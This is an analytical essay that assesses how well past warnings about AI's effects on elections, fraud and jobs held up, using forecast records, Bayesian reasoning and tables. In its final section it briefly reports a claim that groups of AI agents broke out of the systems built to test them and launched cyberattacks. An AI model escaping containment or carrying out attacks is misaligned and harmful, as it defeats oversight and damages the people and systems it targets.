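The third lesson is to favor people who named a bottleneck, something that limits the harm, over those who reasoned only from what a model could do. The sceptics said propagandists were short of an audience rather than text, which explained the 2024 elections better than the falling price of text did. But they were wrong about another bottleneck. They said people mostly believe what they already want to believe, yet in long conversations chatbots later persuaded almost half of the people who disagreed with them. Reasoning from capability alone also worked sometimes, as in Europol's warning about phishing. And a forecast can be on track for the wrong reasons, as Deloitte's fraud total has been so far.

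All three lessons come from the same few dozen claims that they are supposed to explain, so they need testing on warnings made later.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People who warned about AI can reply that their predictions failed only because others acted on them. A flood warning has not failed if the town builds a wall and stays dry. This objection can't be dismissed in general, but it can be checked in particular cases by looking at similar times or places where no one took precautions.

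Some defenses mattered. OpenAI's tests suggest that the share of unsafe replies to users in distress fell from about 60% to 8% between July and October 2025. Clarkesworld stopped the flood of machine-written stories by closing submissions for three weeks. In both cases, though, people acted because the harm had already begun. Marcus had warned about deaths linked to chatbots in December 2022, and OpenAI's improvement came more than two years after the first reported death.

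Amazon's limit of three new books a day is closer to real prevention, because the company said it had not yet seen a spike in publishing when it set the limit. That also means nobody can tell whether a spike was coming.

New Hampshire officials testified that the fake Biden robocall had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years, according to The Daily Beast. High turnout alone would not prove that nobody stayed home. Regulators banned AI voices in robocalls and fined the consultant behind the call only afterward, so those measures can't explain why it had so little apparent effect, though they may explain why nobody copied it.

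The 2026 midterms were a better test because some defenses were weaker than in 2024. Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (July 2026) describes a year of cuts to the agencies that detected and disrupted foreign operations. Experts interviewed by News From The States in 2025 had expected such rollbacks to cause trouble in the midterms. Bode and Groome report that local election officials also faced significant barriers to responding to AI risks. Most AI ads had no label, and the chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues tested still made convincing fakes.

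If defenses were the main reason AI did little harm to elections in 2024, the harm should have been much larger in 2026. Early assessments found no sign of this. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies were still catching some operations, and a government that stops looking for foreign propaganda will also find less of it. But prevention seems to explain at most part of AI's small effect on elections. It deserves more credit where someone can name the defense, show that it came first, and find a comparable case without it.

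### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance?

Simon and Altay give six reasons why public debate about AI and elections leaned toward alarm:

1. Companies, academics and experts can benefit from claims that the technology is extremely powerful. A tool that can overthrow a democracy sounds like one that can sell shoes.
2. Journalists and politicians treated computer scientists as authorities on society, although political scientists know more about what changes votes.
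3. Bold claims attract more attention than careful ones, and attention can lead to influence and funding.
4. Politicians want to be seen doing something about a new technology, and it can distract from harder problems.
5. People feel they must act early, before the technology becomes too entrenched to change.
6. Many are sincerely worried, often because they have seen other digital tools used against democracy in their own countries.

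Simon and Altay's list of motives explains why there was so much alarm, but a person can have all of them and still be right. The last two are not really criticisms. Large technical systems do become harder to change, as they acknowledge, and someone who has lived through an online hate campaign may know something that a researcher doesn't.

People can also benefit from playing down the harms. Social media companies would rather hear that AI fakes are rare than that they should spend more on removing them. Sceptical writers also compete for attention, and calling a warning "overblown" makes a better headline than calling it "uncertain". AI executives may switch from alarm to reassurance when their interests change. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites Business Insider as saying that leaders including Altman and Amodei had begun to talk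 less about lost jobs and more about shared benefits because their companies were preparing to go public.

The same report shows the limits of that explanation, because it is mainly about an essay in which Amodei again warned of large and lasting job losses. A speaker's motives are a good reason to check a claim against data, but the check still has to be done. Motives matter most when they would have led the speaker to make the same claim regardless of the facts.

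### What is a good record worth?

Suppose a reader thinks a certain harm has a 20% chance of happening within two years, and then a source warns that it will happen. If the source is right 80% of the time, it will warn in 80% of cases where the harm is coming and in 20% of cases where it isn't. A warning is therefore four times as likely if the harm is coming, so the reader's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance.

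In practice nobody knows a source's accuracy that well. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the source is right 80% of the time or is just guessing, and then learns that its last five predictions all came true. A good forecaster would get all five right about 33% of the time and a guesser about 3%, so the reader can be 91% sure that the source is a good forecaster.

But suppose all five predictions depended on one question, such as whether propagandists could find an audience. Then the source only had to be right once. A good forecaster would be right 80% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the reader should be only 62% sure that the source is a good forecaster.

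| What the reader knows about the source | Chance of the harm after its warning |
|---|---|
| It is right 80% of the time | 50% |
| Its last five predictions came true, on unrelated questions | 46% |
| Its last five predictions came true, but all depended on one question | 35% |
| It has no record | 32% |
| It is guessing | 20% |

Five related successes justify only three percentage points more confidence than no record at all. The record on elections is similar. The sceptics correctly predicted that AI would produce few of the falsehoods and that there would be no large swing, but both predictions concerned the same year and depended heavily on the same argument about audiences. The people who expected chaos likewise made closer to one mistake than a dozen, so it would be unfair to treat everything else they say as discredited.

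A source that warns about everything gives the reader no information, because it would have issued the warning whether or not the harm was likely. If the reader put the chance of a harm at 20% before the warning, it is still 20% afterward, even if some of the source's past warnings came true.

The right response to a warning also depends on costs. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 10%. A reader can therefore doubt a warning and still support a cheap precaution against the harm it describes.

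### Amodei's forecast for office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). This prediction is easier to check than most of the 2023 warnings because it includes figures and a deadline of May 2030. But "could" is compatible with any outcome, so the prediction can only be tested if "could" is read as "will".

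The earliest date in his range passed in May 2026 with unemployment below 5%. That July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (2026). Unemployment had not worsened more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory also forecast that AI would not make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

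Amodei's account of how AI will affect jobs has changed several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he wrote that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. It is good for forecasters to change their minds, but his original prediction still has to be scored as he made it.

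All three lessons suggest discounting Amodei's prediction. He predicted an effect of AI, not how much people would use it, and he expected that effect soon. Axios described business leaders noticing the savings and replacing people "almost overnight", which leaves out most of what slows a company down. McCrory did name a bottleneck, pointing out that no occupation in the government's task database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors.

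However, the warning was right about who would be affected first. Axios expected employers to start by not opening new jobs and not replacing people who left, which is roughly how young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground. The gap the Stanford economists measured between those workers and their peers widened by four points in about a year, to 19%. At that pace it would reach 50% around 2034, four years after Amodei's final date. AI may be responsible for only part of the gap, and the pace could change quickly if AI becomes able to do whole jobs.

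Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, models three scenarios for 2030. Unemployment exceeds its historical range only in the most extreme scenario, where AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and the economy grows by 15% a year. That scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

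The economists gave none of the scenarios a probability. Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) nevertheless took its headline from a result in the extreme scenario, much as headlines in 2023 had exaggerated Goldman's estimate.

The economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). One useful sign would be a doubling of unemployment, from 3% to 6%, in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic's researchers said their method would clearly detect this, but it had not happened by March, Fortune (2026) reported.

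### The alarms before the 2026 midterms

The best forecast about AI in the midterms was modest. In October 2025, Sanders and Schneier wrote in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* that fears of AI manipulating the 2024 election already seemed "quaint". They noted that one party was adopting the technology faster than the other and expected the gap to widen. A year later, Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI-generated ads, according to the report that Deck cites. Sanders and Schneier predicted only who would use AI, which is much easier to get right than how it would affect voters.

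Other warnings in the final weeks resembled those of 2023. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and then raised a similar alarm about 2026. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quoted the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, who called tests of chatbots' safeguards "ominous". The tests showed that several chatbots would make realistic pictures of election fraud, but not whether anyone would see the pictures, believe them or vote differently.

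In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported a different worry, that voters would begin to doubt what was real. This may be the more serious danger, but no one has separated the effect of fakes on trust from the effects of other influences.

| Claim | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear by May 2030 | Half of those jobs | Not yet due | Not yet due |
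| Amodei: AI raises American unemployment sharply by May 2030 | A rate of 10% | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Sanders and Schneier: the parties' use of AI diverges by the 2026 midterms | Three-quarters of AI ads from one side | Not yet due | Borne out |
| AI-made falsehoods cause a large swing in the midterms | 3 points of the national vote | Not yet due | Overstated |
| AI fakes make voters doubt genuine material by the midterms | A measurable fall in trust caused by the fakes | Not yet due | Cannot be scored |

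The verdict on a large swing is an inference, as it was for 2024. It assumes that the swing would have favored the side that paid for most of the AI ads. That side lost both chambers of Congress. The claim in this row is more specific than any of the warnings, so it tests a strong version of what they implied.

A reader who applied the three lessons in October 2026 would have correctly expected a lot of AI material with little visible effect. But this is another success on the same question, so it adds little to what 2024 had already shown.

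### Why the record says less about far more capable systems

Sceptics who were right about elections were often wrong about how fast AI would improve. In his New Year review, Marcus wrote that models at GPT-4's level were still everywhere and that his claims about diminishing returns had held up, with "a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's newly announced o3. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has made that judgment out of date. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor had listed losing control of AI among the "speculative" dangers. By the summer of 2026, as Olorunnipa noted in a passage quoted by Political Wire, large groups of AI agents had broken out of the systems built to test them and launched advanced cyberattacks.

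Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the scores that LLMs later achieved.

| Test for LLMs | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
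| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters did worse on all three tests, even though the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A good general record was little help in predicting AI progress, and skill in predicting AI progress may be just as little help in predicting its effects on society. For example, fakes improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but nobody could find their effect on the vote.

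How much weight to give warnings about much more capable systems therefore depends on why the earlier harm stayed small. Some of the limits come from people. Voters have only so many hours a day to look at political messages, and a better model won't change that. But job losses and cyberattacks were probably held back by the limits of the models of the time, so the slow start of both is a poor guide to the effects of systems that can do a whole job or run a whole attack.

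The growth of spam and sexual deepfakes also doesn't make it more likely that AI will escape human control, because those harms came from people using fairly simple tools for familiar purposes. There are no past cases to compare with claims about AI that improves itself. McCrory expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by mid-2027, but he said standard economic models allow for something like a "singularity" if AI begins to automate innovation.
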